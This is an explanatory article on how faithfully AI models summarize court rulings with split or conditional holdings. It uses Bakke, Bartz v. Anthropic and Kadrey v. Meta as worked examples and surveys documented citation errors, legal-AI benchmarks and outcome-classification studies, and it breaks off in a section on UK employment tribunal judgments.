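# Faithfulness of AI summaries of court rulings with split or nuanced holdings

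## What a split or conditional ruling decides

Many people now learn about court rulings, which can run to dozens of pages, from summaries written by language models. A summary is faithful if someone who reads nothing else comes away with a correct idea of what the court decided. That is fairly easy to achieve when one side simply wins, but a court may allow one act and forbid another in the same ruling, or rule for a defendant only because the plaintiff brought too little evidence. A summary that just names a winner then leaves out much of the decision, even if every sentence in it is true. Few researchers have tested AI summaries on rulings of this kind. Most of the evidence concerns legal summaries in general or summaries of other texts, and weighing it takes some knowledge of how courts put a ruling together.

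### The parts of a ruling

The disposition is what the court orders. An appeals court affirms when it concludes that the lower tribunal decided correctly and lets the judgment stand (US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, *Glossary of Terms*, 2022). It can also reverse the judgment, send the case back, or do a mix of these, such as affirming one part and reversing another. The holding is the court's answer to a legal question it had to decide. Lawyers call a judge's remarks dicta when they were not needed to reach the result. Later courts may find dicta persuasive but need not follow them.

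Several judges usually hear an appeal together, and they may disagree. A majority opinion supports the court's judgment and has the votes of more than half the judges. According to the US Courts' *Grove City College v. Bell* glossary, a concurring opinion supports the same result for reasons the majority opinion does not give. A dissenting opinion disagrees with the majority, and a judge may also concur in part and dissent in part. When no opinion attracts a majority, the one with the most votes is the plurality opinion. The US Courts' *Glossary* treats its result as precedent, while later courts may cite its reasoning but need not follow it. Votes for a result are therefore counted separately from votes for a reason. Under the definition in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Glossary* (2026), a concurring judge can accept the whole disposition and reject all of its reasoning.

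### How rulings divide

A mixed ruling reaches different outcomes for different claims, parties, acts or remedies. A court may let a contract claim proceed but dismiss a fraud claim. It may hold a company liable and clear its director, or permit one use of a book and forbid another. It may find that an agency broke the law but refuse the injunction the plaintiff wanted. Any of these outcomes can also be conditional, meaning that it depends on a fact, a limit or a procedural stage without which the court might have ruled differently. For example, a judge who declines to end a case before trial has often decided only that the case can continue.

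The judges' votes can also split a ruling, and the standard example is *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The medical school at the University of California, Davis, reserved 16 of its 100 yearly places for a program for disadvantaged minority applicants. Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom the school had twice rejected, sued. California's courts struck down the program and barred the school from considering race at all, and the state's highest court ordered the school to admit him. The US Supreme Court affirmed Bakke's admission and the ruling against the program, but reversed the ban on considering race in future admissions.

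Four justices, with John Paul Stevens writing, voted for Bakke because they thought the program violated Title VI, a federal statute against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. They did not think the case raised whether race could ever count. Four others, among them William Brennan, thought the school could use race to remedy the long underrepresentation of minorities in medicine. Lewis Powell voted with Stevens's group against the program and with Brennan's group against the ban. He alone reasoned that a diverse student body could justify some consideration of race, but not a program that shut out applicants like Bakke. A 1978 Cato Institute analysis pointed out that each of the three judgments had five votes. Powell was the only justice who agreed with all three.

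So the sentence "the Court held that diversity can justify considering race" credits the Court with reasoning that was Justice Powell's alone. Lower courts disagreed for decades about whether that reasoning bound them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases*, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that it did not, because no other justice had joined Powell's opinion. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court acknowledged the confusion but said it had no need to resolve it, since it now endorsed Powell's view itself. The Court has since overturned *Bakke*.

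The US Supreme Court already had a rule for such cases when it decided *Bakke*. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no single rationale has the support of five justices, the holding is the position of those who agreed with the result on the "narrowest grounds". The Court applied this rule to *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, an obscenity case from 1966. Three justices there had protected any material that was not "utterly without redeeming social value", while two others wanted to protect even material that had no such value. The three had taken the narrower position, so their test was the law until the Court adopted a stricter one in June 1973. The defendants in *Marks* had acted before that date, so the Court gave them the benefit of the older test. This holding is itself conditional, because it blocks the newer test only to the extent that it would punish conduct the older one allowed.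 The defendants still kept any part of the newer law that helped them.

Courts disagree about what "narrowest" means. *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes two readings. Some courts look for reasoning that at least five justices share, if only implicitly, and treat a ruling without it as binding only in its specific result. Others follow whichever opinion gives the most case-specific basis for the result, even if most justices reject its reasoning. Courts split this way over *Freeman v. United States*, a case about reducing prison sentences after a plea agreement. Most federal appeals courts treated Justice Sonia Sotomayor's solo opinion as binding, although the other eight justices disagreed with her approach, while a few concluded that the case had no controlling opinion. The Supreme Court could have settled the question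 in *Hughes v. United States* in 2018 but decided that case on other grounds. A summarizer may have no single holding to report for such a ruling, but it can still give the disposition, the votes and the grounds on which each group of justices relied.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic* as an outcome table

A single judge can also issue a split ruling. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors and two of their companies sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, for copying their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It kept all the files in a central library and drew on them to train its models.

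Anthropic's defense was fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only for training. Judge William Alsup disagreed, and his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied the four factors separately to three sets of copies. For the training copies, every factor except the nature of the works favored Anthropic. For the scans of purchased books, two factors favored it, one was neutral and one weighed slightly against it. For the pirated library copies, all four weighed against it.

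An outcome table lists each question a ruling decided, with its result and conditions. For *Bartz*, the table also needs a row noting that the plaintiffs never alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their works, because Alsup relied on the absence of that allegation in his reasoning on training.

| Question | Result | Conditions | Procedural stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the authors' books to train language models | Fair use | The authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text. The result is not limited to purchased books. | Summary judgment for Anthropic |
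| Scanning purchased print books | Fair use, for a different and narrower reason | Anthropic destroyed each paper copy, replaced it with one digital copy and did not distribute that copy. | Summary judgment for Anthropic |
| Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library | Not excused as fair use | Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts. Buying a copy later does not remove liability but may affect damages. | Summary judgment denied; trial to follow on these copies and damages |
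| Making other copies from the library, not for training | Undecided | The record held too little evidence. | Summary judgment denied; question open |
| Infringing text in Claude's output | Not before the court | The authors alleged none and remain free to sue if it appears. | No ruling |

Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, and the judge must read the evidence in favor of the side that did not ask for it. Only Anthropic had asked, so the denial on the pirated copies did not give the authors a judgment of their own. Alsup noted that if they had moved for one, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favor. Saying that he "found Anthropic liable for piracy" therefore overstates the ruling. But he left little doubt about his view of the law, so saying that he "left the piracy question open" understates it.

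Conditions can also appear far from the result. Alsup repeatedly noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged infringing outputs, and wrote that such outputs would make this a different case. A reader who turned straight to his formal conclusion would find the results in the first four rows, but neither the point about outputs nor the destroyed paper copies.

One of the most quotable passages is a remark rather than a holding, so it does not belong in any row of the table. Alsup wrote firmly that pirating a book one could have bought is infringement even if the copier immediately uses it for training and then discards it. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept its copies.

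### *Kadrey v. Meta*, a win on a limited record

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled in a similar suit. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim. The disposition is a clearer win than Anthropic's, but the reasoning greatly limits it.

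The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had cost them licensing fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because neither side's expert had extracted more than about 50 words of any of their books from Llama, and the second because, in his view, the law does not entitle authors to the market for licensing books as training data. He thought they might have won by arguing that models like Llama will flood the market with competing books, but they had left that argument out of their complaint and presented no meaningful evidence for it. He wrote that the market question would have gone to a jury if they had presented any evidence that a jury could have used in their favor.

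Chhabria wrote that the ruling affects only these thirteen authors, because the case was not a class action, and that it does not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling did not resolve the claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* disposed of a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and again tied the fair use finding to the evidence that the parties had presented.

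Chhabria considered whether training on protected works without permission is generally illegal and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a commentary published the same day as the ruling, classed that view as dicta. This seems right, since Chhabria contrasted his general understanding of the technology with the evidence on which he had to decide.

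A summarizer can therefore misstate *Kadrey* by saying the court held that Meta's training was lawful, though Chhabria expressly denied holding this, or by presenting his remark that training on copyrighted books is usually illegal as a holding. Reporting the two cases together can also mislead, because the judges treated pirated downloads differently. Alsup required a separate justification for the pirated library, while Chhabria judged the downloading in light of the training that followed.

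### Flattening, omission and contradiction

Flattening means reporting a mixed or conditional ruling as one unqualified outcome. A summary can do this by presenting one row of the table as the whole ruling, as in "Anthropic won its copyright case." It can also keep the result but drop the condition. "Scanning purchased books is fair use" omits that Anthropic destroyed the originals and kept the scans to itself, so a company that planned to scan its books and sell the files would wrongly think the ruling covered it. A summary can also overstate scope or finality, for example by extending a ruling about thirteen authors to authors in general, or by presenting one trial judge's decision on a thin record as settled law.

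Most flattening is omission, where a summary leaves out something the reader needs to know what was decided. Some summaries go further and contradict the ruling by saying something it shows to be false. A small change in wording can turn an omission into a contradiction. "Anthropic's training on the books was fair use" omits the pirated library, while "Anthropic's copying of the books was fair use" contradicts the ruling, because filling that library also involved copying.

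Misattribution is a separate fault. Judges set out arguments at length before rejecting them, and a summarizer can mistake a party's argument, or a dissent, for the holding. Anthropic argued that its central library was part of the training use, and Alsup restated that argument before disagreeing with it. A summary that attributes the argument to him might list every act separately and include all the conditions, but still get the central point backwards. Finding this error requires checking whose view each sentence reports, not just looking for omissions as one would for flattening.

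Omissions are harder to spot. Suppose a model produces these three sentences: "Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. Judge Alsup found that training language models on the books was highly transformative. He ruled that it was fair use and granted Anthropic summary judgment on that question." Each sentence would pass a check against the order, but a reader will still conclude that Anthropic won. People expect a summary to include whatever mattered most, so when it doesn't mention piracy, they assume there was nothing important to report. But a trial was coming over millions of pirated books, and Anthropic settled that part of the case two months later for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

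People also write partial summaries of split rulings. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) is accurate but gives only half the ruling, though the article's second sentence adds the piracy claims. The law firm Hogan Lovells described the training result as covering "lawfully acquired" books. That is true, but it could lead readers to infer that training on pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup did not distinguish between the two when he ruled on training.

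A summary can avoid this error and still be short. This one gives the main outcomes in 24 words: "Training on the authors' books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but Anthropic must face trial over the pirated copies in its library." It leaves out that *Bartz* did not address claims over a chatbot's output and that the scanned paper originals were destroyed. Whether these count as omissions depends on the reader. An author who is thinking of suing over a chatbot's output needs the first point, and an archivist who scans books needs the second. Someone following the news may need neither, so anyone who scores summaries against the table has to decide beforehand which conditions a summary must keep.

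## Documented errors in summaries of rulings

Misreports of real rulings fall into four main types: merged outcomes, dropped conditions, overstated scope and misattribution. Invented cases, the most publicized failure of AI in court, are a separate problem because there is no ruling to misreport. The public record contains many misattributions but few clear examples of merged outcomes or dropped conditions. This is weak evidence of how common each error is, since much of the record comes from judges and opposing lawyers, who look for statements they can prove false.

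### *NFIB v. Sebelius* and the television networks

Journalists made the best-known error of this kind a decade before lawyers had chatbots. On June 28, 2012, in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the US Supreme Court upheld the individual mandate in President Barack Obama's health care law. The mandate required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment to the government. CNN and Fox News told their viewers that the Court had struck it down, and both corrected themselves within minutes.

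The government had defended the mandate on two main grounds. It first argued that Congress may regulate commerce between the states, and that people who go without insurance affect that commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this argument because, in his view, Congress can regulate what people do in a market but cannot order them to enter one. The government's fallback argument was that the payment works as a tax, and Congress has the power to tax. Roberts and four other justices accepted that argument, so the mandate stood.

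His opinion and the official summary printed before it both dealt with the commerce argument first. Journalists at both networks read there that the argument had failed and reported that the mandate had failed too. They merged the outcome on one ground with the outcome on the mandate, so their reports contradicted the ruling. An outcome table would have a row for whether the mandate stands and would list the failed commerce argument as part of the reasoning.

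Skimming was also risky because the opinion treated the payment as a tax in one part but not in another, so a summary could quote either part accurately and still mislead. Before reaching either ground, Roberts had to decide whether the case had come too early, since a federal statute bars most suits that try to stop the government from collecting a tax. He concluded that the statute did not apply, because Congress had labeled the payment a penalty. That label did not matter when he considered Congress's power to tax.

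In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, four dissenting justices agreed with Roberts that the commerce power did not support the mandate, while four others agreed with him that the taxing power did. He was the only justice on the winning side of both questions, as Powell was in *Bakke*.

Even the corrected reports that the Court had upheld the law oversimplified the ruling. The law also expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and states that refused to take part could lose all their Medicaid funding. Seven justices found that threat unconstitutional. The expansion remained in place, but each state could now decline it without losing its existing funding.

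Haste explains most of what went wrong that morning, and CNN later said it regretted not waiting to report the full opinion. A language model can process an entire long opinion before it starts writing a summary, so its errors need another explanation.

### Tests of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how commercial AI products handle case law, reported in *Hallucination-Free?*. They preregistered the study, fixing their questions and methods before they saw any results. They wrote more than 200 legal questions by hand and put them to three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, for comparison. They then checked the answers against the law.

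Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the vendors had promised better. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that the method behind Westlaw's tool cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

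The 17% to 33% hallucination rates cover answers to legal questions rather than summaries of a given ruling. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if it did not address the question or made factual claims without citing anything. An answer to "Who won *Bartz*?" that gave only the training result, correctly stated and properly cited, would not fit either definition well. The rates therefore measure false statements and false sourcing, and probably miss many answers that reduce a split ruling to one of its holdings.

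Magesh and colleagues found answers that misread a case's holding and others that mistook a litigant's argument for the court's ruling. In one example, a question to Ask Practical Law AI misstated Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage, which she had joined. The tool did not correct the error about her vote and added further false information about the case.

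Two more of their examples fit the four types less neatly. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. A summary of *Casey* alone could describe that test faithfully and still mislead a reader about current law. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules for the claim that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to excuse a party who misses them. In *Kontrick v. Ryan*, the Supreme Court had held the opposite about deadlines under a related provision. With the care about scope that a good summary needs, Magesh and colleagues did not extend that holding to every bankruptcy deadline and wrote only that the tool's claim was unlikely to be true.

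All three legal products used retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question, so that the model can draw on their text instead of on what it retained from training. This should help with rulings, since the model has the opinion itself. But Magesh and colleagues describe how a model could still drop conditions. Some legal rules apply only in special circumstances and conflict with a broader rule. A model has probably seen far more text about the broad rule during training, and it may follow that text even when the retrieved document sets out the exception. Magesh and colleagues offer this as a reason to expect problems and do not measure how often it happens.

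The products in that test date from 2024, and GPT-4 is several generations behind current models, so 17% to 33% is not a reliable error rate for legal tools in late 2026. Whether newer tools are much better is less clear. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) concludes that hallucination rates are not consistently falling, and argues that the work of checking would grow even if they were. Its experiment tests whether AI can help with the checking. It uses excerpts from existing legal briefs, with one fault planted in a citation, such as an impossible page number or a case name that belongs to a different citation. Lawyers using recent products still get into trouble. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court warned that the risk remains even when a tool is backed by trusted legal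 technology companies.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), another recent benchmark, classifies the mistakes of legal AI agents, including 19 types of error in the substance of legal reasoning. It has one type for sources that do not exist and another for real sources that the model describes inaccurately or applies where they do not belong. For example, a model might cite a civil code article on a married couple's joint debts when the article is about their joint property. The second type is too broad to distinguish a summary that reversed a holding from one that merely stretched it, and it might not cover a summary that left out half the outcomes.

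### A party's argument taken for a holding

In November 2025, a California judge ruled on a motion in software developer Aaron Greenspan's lawsuit against Elon Musk and others. The defendants had filed the motion under a state law that lets people ask a court to throw out claims aimed at their speech. Greenspan objected that they had filed too late. The judge allowed the motion anyway and, in a handwritten addition to the order, cited *Jones v. Goodman* for the rule that an amended motion counts as filed on the date of the original if the original substantially complied with the rules.

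In *Jones*, that rule appears only as something the defendants argued. Above the Law's *Court's Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination* pointed out that the court described the defendants' position and, in the next paragraph, called their arguments "not well taken". The defendants relied on a doctrine that lets an amended complaint keep the original's filing date, but they gave the court no authority for extending it to motions. The order also put part of the supposed rule in quotation marks, but the quoted wording does not appear in *Jones*.

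This is a clear misattribution. *Jones* is a real case on the right subject, and it contains the words "substantial compliance". Checking that the case exists would not have revealed the error, and searching it for the key phrase might not have either. A reader had to notice that the passage begins with "Defendants contend". The error may have done little harm here, since the judge also relied on the court's discretion to hear late motions, but a later court could have cited the order as authority for the rule that *Jones* rejected.

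Above the Law suspected AI, because chatbots are prone to this mistake, but allowed that a judge or clerk might have made it unaided. That seems to be what happened. In January, *Judge Dispels Man's Claim That AI Generated Musk-Tesla Opinion* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the judge in what appears to be the same case refused to reconsider and blamed clerical errors and a misreading of precedent, not AI. So the incident, like the 2012 broadcasts, is evidence of human error, and it shows that the type of error alone is not enough to identify AI as the cause.

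In the experiment reported in *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025), ChatGPT had to extract the principles of law from court judgments, a task close to listing holdings. It wrongly returned some facts of the case and some statements that the judgment quoted from the parties as principles. The paper describes these errors as easy to spot and identifies principles that ChatGPT made up entirely, which often looked convincing, as the greater concern. Above the Law, by contrast, considered subtle misreadings of real cases the more insidious danger. These views are compatible because a researcher who compares each extracted passage with the judgment will soon see that a party was speaking, while a reader who has only the summary has nothing to indicate this.

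### Real cases with false descriptions

Lawyers have also filed AI-assisted briefs that cite real cases for things the courts never said. One example comes from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over whether one side had to advance the other's legal fees. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with generative AI. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained made-up citations, quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, and filed a corrected version.

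The corrected brief in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that Delaware courts recognize that the financial interests of fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, nearly always align with those of the organizations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that it contains no such idea and is about using corporate funds for personal benefit. The lawyer had already written to the court that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

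This error counts as a contradiction because the brief attributes a plausible general statement to a case that does not contain it, though none of the four labels fits perfectly. The brief did not merge outcomes, lose a condition, or present a losing party's argument as the court's. The episode also shows how a superficial correction can make a bad summary harder to catch. Anyone can expose a false quotation by searching the opinion for it, but once the same words become a paraphrase, a checker has to read the case and judge what it stands for.

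Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain in July why she should not sanction them. According to Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, her final opinion on November 13, 2026 ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm. Under Delaware's rules, a firm shares responsibility for such violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and Will accepted that the firm's AI policy and training program qualified. The plaintiffs had already won the underlying dispute over fees in February.

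A headline such as "Court fines law firm over AI errors" would merge two outcomes, and "AI errors sink brief" would suggest that the plaintiffs lost. The legal news service Law360 reported in its headline that the attorney was fined and the firm was not. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, also gives both results. But it adds that nobody has reported what the errors were, although Will had described them in July. According to the register, its summaries are automatically checked against their sources, but the only source it lists is the Law360 article, and such a check cannot supply details missing from the source.

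Courts themselves sometimes flag mixed outcomes in very few words. Delaware Courts' *All Courts Opinions and Orders*, an index of recent decisions, describes a ruling issued on the same day as *Leiske* as granting a motion to dismiss "in part" and denying it "in part". The entry does not specify which claims survived, but it makes clear that neither side won outright. The entry for *Leiske* states only that the opinion concerns a sanction.

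Other courts have found similar errors, usually with less detail:

- Will had met the problem a year earlier. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.*, told a man who was representing himself that some of his authorities "do not stand for the cited propositions".
- In Delaware Superior Court's *Lillard v. Offit Kurman, P.A.* (2025), the plaintiff acknowledged using generative AI. The judge found that he had cited a California case as if it concerned an attorney's conduct, when it concerned an accountant's. This is an error of scope, because whether a rule for one profession covers another is a separate legal question.
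- The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five attorneys in a case against the retailer Overstock had signed filings with "fabricated and misrepresented legal authority". It then treated them differently, sanctioning four in proportion to their roles and releasing the fifth from further sanctions.
- The Justice Department's misconduct office, in a finding that Brinsa also describes, reported that a federal prosecutor had filed a document with invented quotations and misstated holdings. He blamed a draft filed by mistake and did not tell the court that the errors came from an AI platform.

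Like the Delaware lawyer, the lawyers in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* made only a superficial correction. According to Vaquill, they deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup.

### News assistants

The BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 100 questions about the news. Journalists graded the answers and found significant problems in 51% of them. One question was whether Lucy Letby, a British nurse convicted of murdering babies in her care, is innocent. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The reply made no false statement about the jury's mixed 2023 verdict, but it left out the convictions, as well as the two counts on which the jury acquitted Letby and the six on which it could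 not agree.

In a larger audit that October, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. These percentages cover all kinds of news, and the models behind the assistants have since changed, so the results are a reason to test chatbots on court news but not an estimate of their error rate on it.

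### Counting misrepresented rulings

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the largest database of AI errors in court. Each entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, except for a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin tags the errors by type, including misrepresented case law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the subject famous, he counts ten cases that ChatGPT invented and seven that were misrepresented.

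The tag for misrepresented precedents is fairly common in Charlotin's database. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) examined 719 entries and found that made-up citations were the most common type of error and that misrepresented precedents were also frequent. In a late January 2026 version of the database, Charlotin had given the tag to 16 of the 50 most recent entries, or 32%. Those 16 entries list 33 misrepresented cases in total, six of them from a single dispute over social security benefits.

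Vaquill reported 2,184 entries in the whole database on October 10, 2026. If the January share held throughout, about 700 of them would involve misrepresented case law. But that share comes from only 50 entries, so even if those two weeks in January were typical, the true number could plausibly be between about 450 and 1,000. The tag also covers much more than flattening. It would apply both to the case of the litigant who presented an accountant as an attorney and to a summary that left the condition out of a conditional holding, so the total does not indicate how many of these errors involved mixed rulings.

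Of the 16 January entries with misrepresented cases, 15 also contained at least one invented case. People who don't check their citations may make both mistakes. But it's also likely that judges and opponents first become suspicious when they can't find a cited case, and then read the real ones more closely. A brief that cited only real cases but subtly distorted their holdings would look more careful and attract less attention. If so, the database undercounts filings that misrepresent real cases without inventing any.

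None of these collections can show how often ordinary AI summaries oversimplify rulings. Calculating a rate requires a total, and as Vaquill notes about the database, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Filings also differ from summaries. Lawyers usually cite a case for one point, and if they do so fairly, they have no duty to report everything else the court decided. Their opponents have a strong reason to look for errors, but a client who reads a summary of a ruling, or a voter who asks a chatbot about one, has no opponent to check it. If the summary is accurate but incomplete, they may never learn that half the decision is missing. Better evidence on rates comes from studies that start with a known set of rulings and compare each one with its summary, such as error analyses of Supreme Court summaries and controlled tests of what models leave out.

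## How well models recognize a mixed outcome

Researchers usually test whether a model recognizes a mixed outcome by having it sort rulings into categories such as "affirmed", "reversed" and "affirmed in part", since errors are then easy to count. These tests don't involve summaries, and a model that picks the right category can still write a one-sided summary. But a model that mistakes a mixed ruling for an outright win is unlikely to summarize it faithfully.

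This test has two versions that are easy to confuse. In one, the model gets the court's full opinion and has to find the outcome, as a summarizer must. In the other, it gets only the facts and the parties' claims or arguments, and has to predict the outcome. Prediction is much harder because the text is not supposed to contain the answer, and legal experts often get it wrong too. A poor prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a model would misread a mixed ruling.

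### What an accuracy figure can hide

Most rulings are not mixed, so a system can ignore mixed outcomes and still look accurate. In a hypothetical set of 100 rulings, plaintiffs won 50, defendants won 35 and 15 were mixed. System A labels every one-sided ruling correctly but calls all 15 mixed rulings plaintiff wins. System B recognizes 12 of the mixed rulings and calls the other three plaintiff wins, but it also labels six plaintiff wins and six defendant wins as mixed. Both systems are 85% accurate, even though A misses every mixed ruling.

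Scoring each class of outcome separately shows the difference. Recall is the share of the rulings in a class that the system identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the times the system names that class that it is right. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes, so the 15 mixed rulings as a group count as much as the 50 plaintiff wins.

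| Hypothetical score | System A, never "mixed" | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Recall on mixed rulings | 0% | 80% |
| F1, plaintiff wins | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| F1, defendant wins | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| F1, mixed rulings | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Some papers weight each class by its size instead, which lets the common outcomes dominate again. Macro-averaging, by contrast, can let a class with only a handful of cases pull down the whole average. The most useful figures for mixed rulings are the recall and precision for that class alone.

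### Reading the outcome from a full opinion

The largest test of how well models read rulings comes from political science. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used a language model to code about 440,000 published opinions of the US federal appeals courts from 1892 to 2025, mainly to classify each ruling as liberal or conservative. Researchers had previously relied on the Songer database, a sample of about 23,000 hand-coded cases. The new coding took about a week and cost roughly $3,000 with Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download.

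Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec asked the model for facts first and applied the codebook's rules afterwards, because asking directly whether a ruling was liberal had produced inconsistent answers. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation, for example, a win for either side can sound liberal. The model first reported the parties, the dispute and the court's order. On a second pass, it identified the interest at stake, such as a taxpayer's, and whether the party with that interest had appealed. An ordinary computer program then looked up how the codebook classifies that outcome. If a taxpayer appealed and the court reversed, the taxpayer won, which the codebook counts as conservative.

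This method suits mixed rulings because it separates what the court ordered from what the order means for each side. It also lets a researcher find which fact the model misread when a result is wrong. The second prompt discouraged the model from answering "mixed" just because a case was hard. Before giving that answer, the model had to check that the party had gained something meaningful on some issues and lost something meaningful on others.

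The model agreed with the human coders 85% to 90% of the time on key facts such as the subject of the case and the types of party, and about 80% of the time on ideological direction. It chose the same disposition as the coders, from ten possible codes, in 87% of cases. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec grouped those codes into four results: a win for the appellant (the side that appealed), a win for the respondent (the other side), a mixed outcome, or neither. Agreement rose to 92.9% on these four results.

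The model did worse on mixed outcomes than on outright wins. It recognized 1,684 of the 2,129 rulings that human coders had classified as mixed, a recall of 79%, compared with 97% for respondent wins and 94% for appellant wins. It flattened 439 of the mixed rulings, or about one in five, into an outright win for one side, more often the appellant.

The model also made the opposite mistake, coding 514 one-sided wins as mixed. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the totals, with the model coding 2,239 rulings as mixed and people coding 2,129. The model's results therefore give about the right rate of split outcomes in appeals courts, but may be wrong about a particular case.

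The 92.9% figure mostly reflects performance on other rulings, because mixed outcomes made up only 9% of the hand-coded cases. A coder that never answered "mixed" but got every other ruling right would have scored 90.7%.

In the ten-code results, the model recognized 72% of the 902 cases "affirmed in part and reversed in part" as mixed, but it chose the exact code for only 35%. In another 328 cases, it chose a neighboring code that adds a remand, meaning that the case goes back to the lower court. This confusion matters to the parties, who need to know whether their case is over.

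Some of the disagreements are probably human errors or close calls. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec compared both sets of codes with the federal courts' administrative records, which matched the model's dispositions 88.9% of the time and the human coders' 88.3%. They concluded that many of the model's apparent errors are reasonable differences of opinion. That conclusion seems fair for dispositions in general, but the comparison does not isolate mixed dispositions, where the model was weakest.

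The same model can also give different answers about the same ruling. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec ran one model through different computing providers, variables such as the disposition matched exactly only about 80% to 85% of the time, although overall accuracy barely changed. These differences matter little in a study of thousands of cases, but they matter more to a reader who relies on a summary of one ruling from a single run.

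Qwen3-235B dates from the summer of 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed about as well in spot checks on samples of roughly 1,000 cases, but stronger models have since been released, so 79% probably understates what the best systems can do in late 2026. However, coding the outcome correctly is not enough for a faithful summary. A model could correctly code *Bakke* as affirmed in part and reversed in part without identifying which parts were affirmed. It could also correctly code *Kadrey* as a win for Meta on the training claim but miss every limit Judge Chhabria put on that ruling.

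### An earlier check on UK employment judgments

An older study shows what can go wrong when a model must reduce an outcome to one label. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) had GPT-4 extract information from 260 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. GPT-4 described each outcome in its own words and then chose one of four labels: "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" or "other". A legal expert checked the results under a law professor's supervision.

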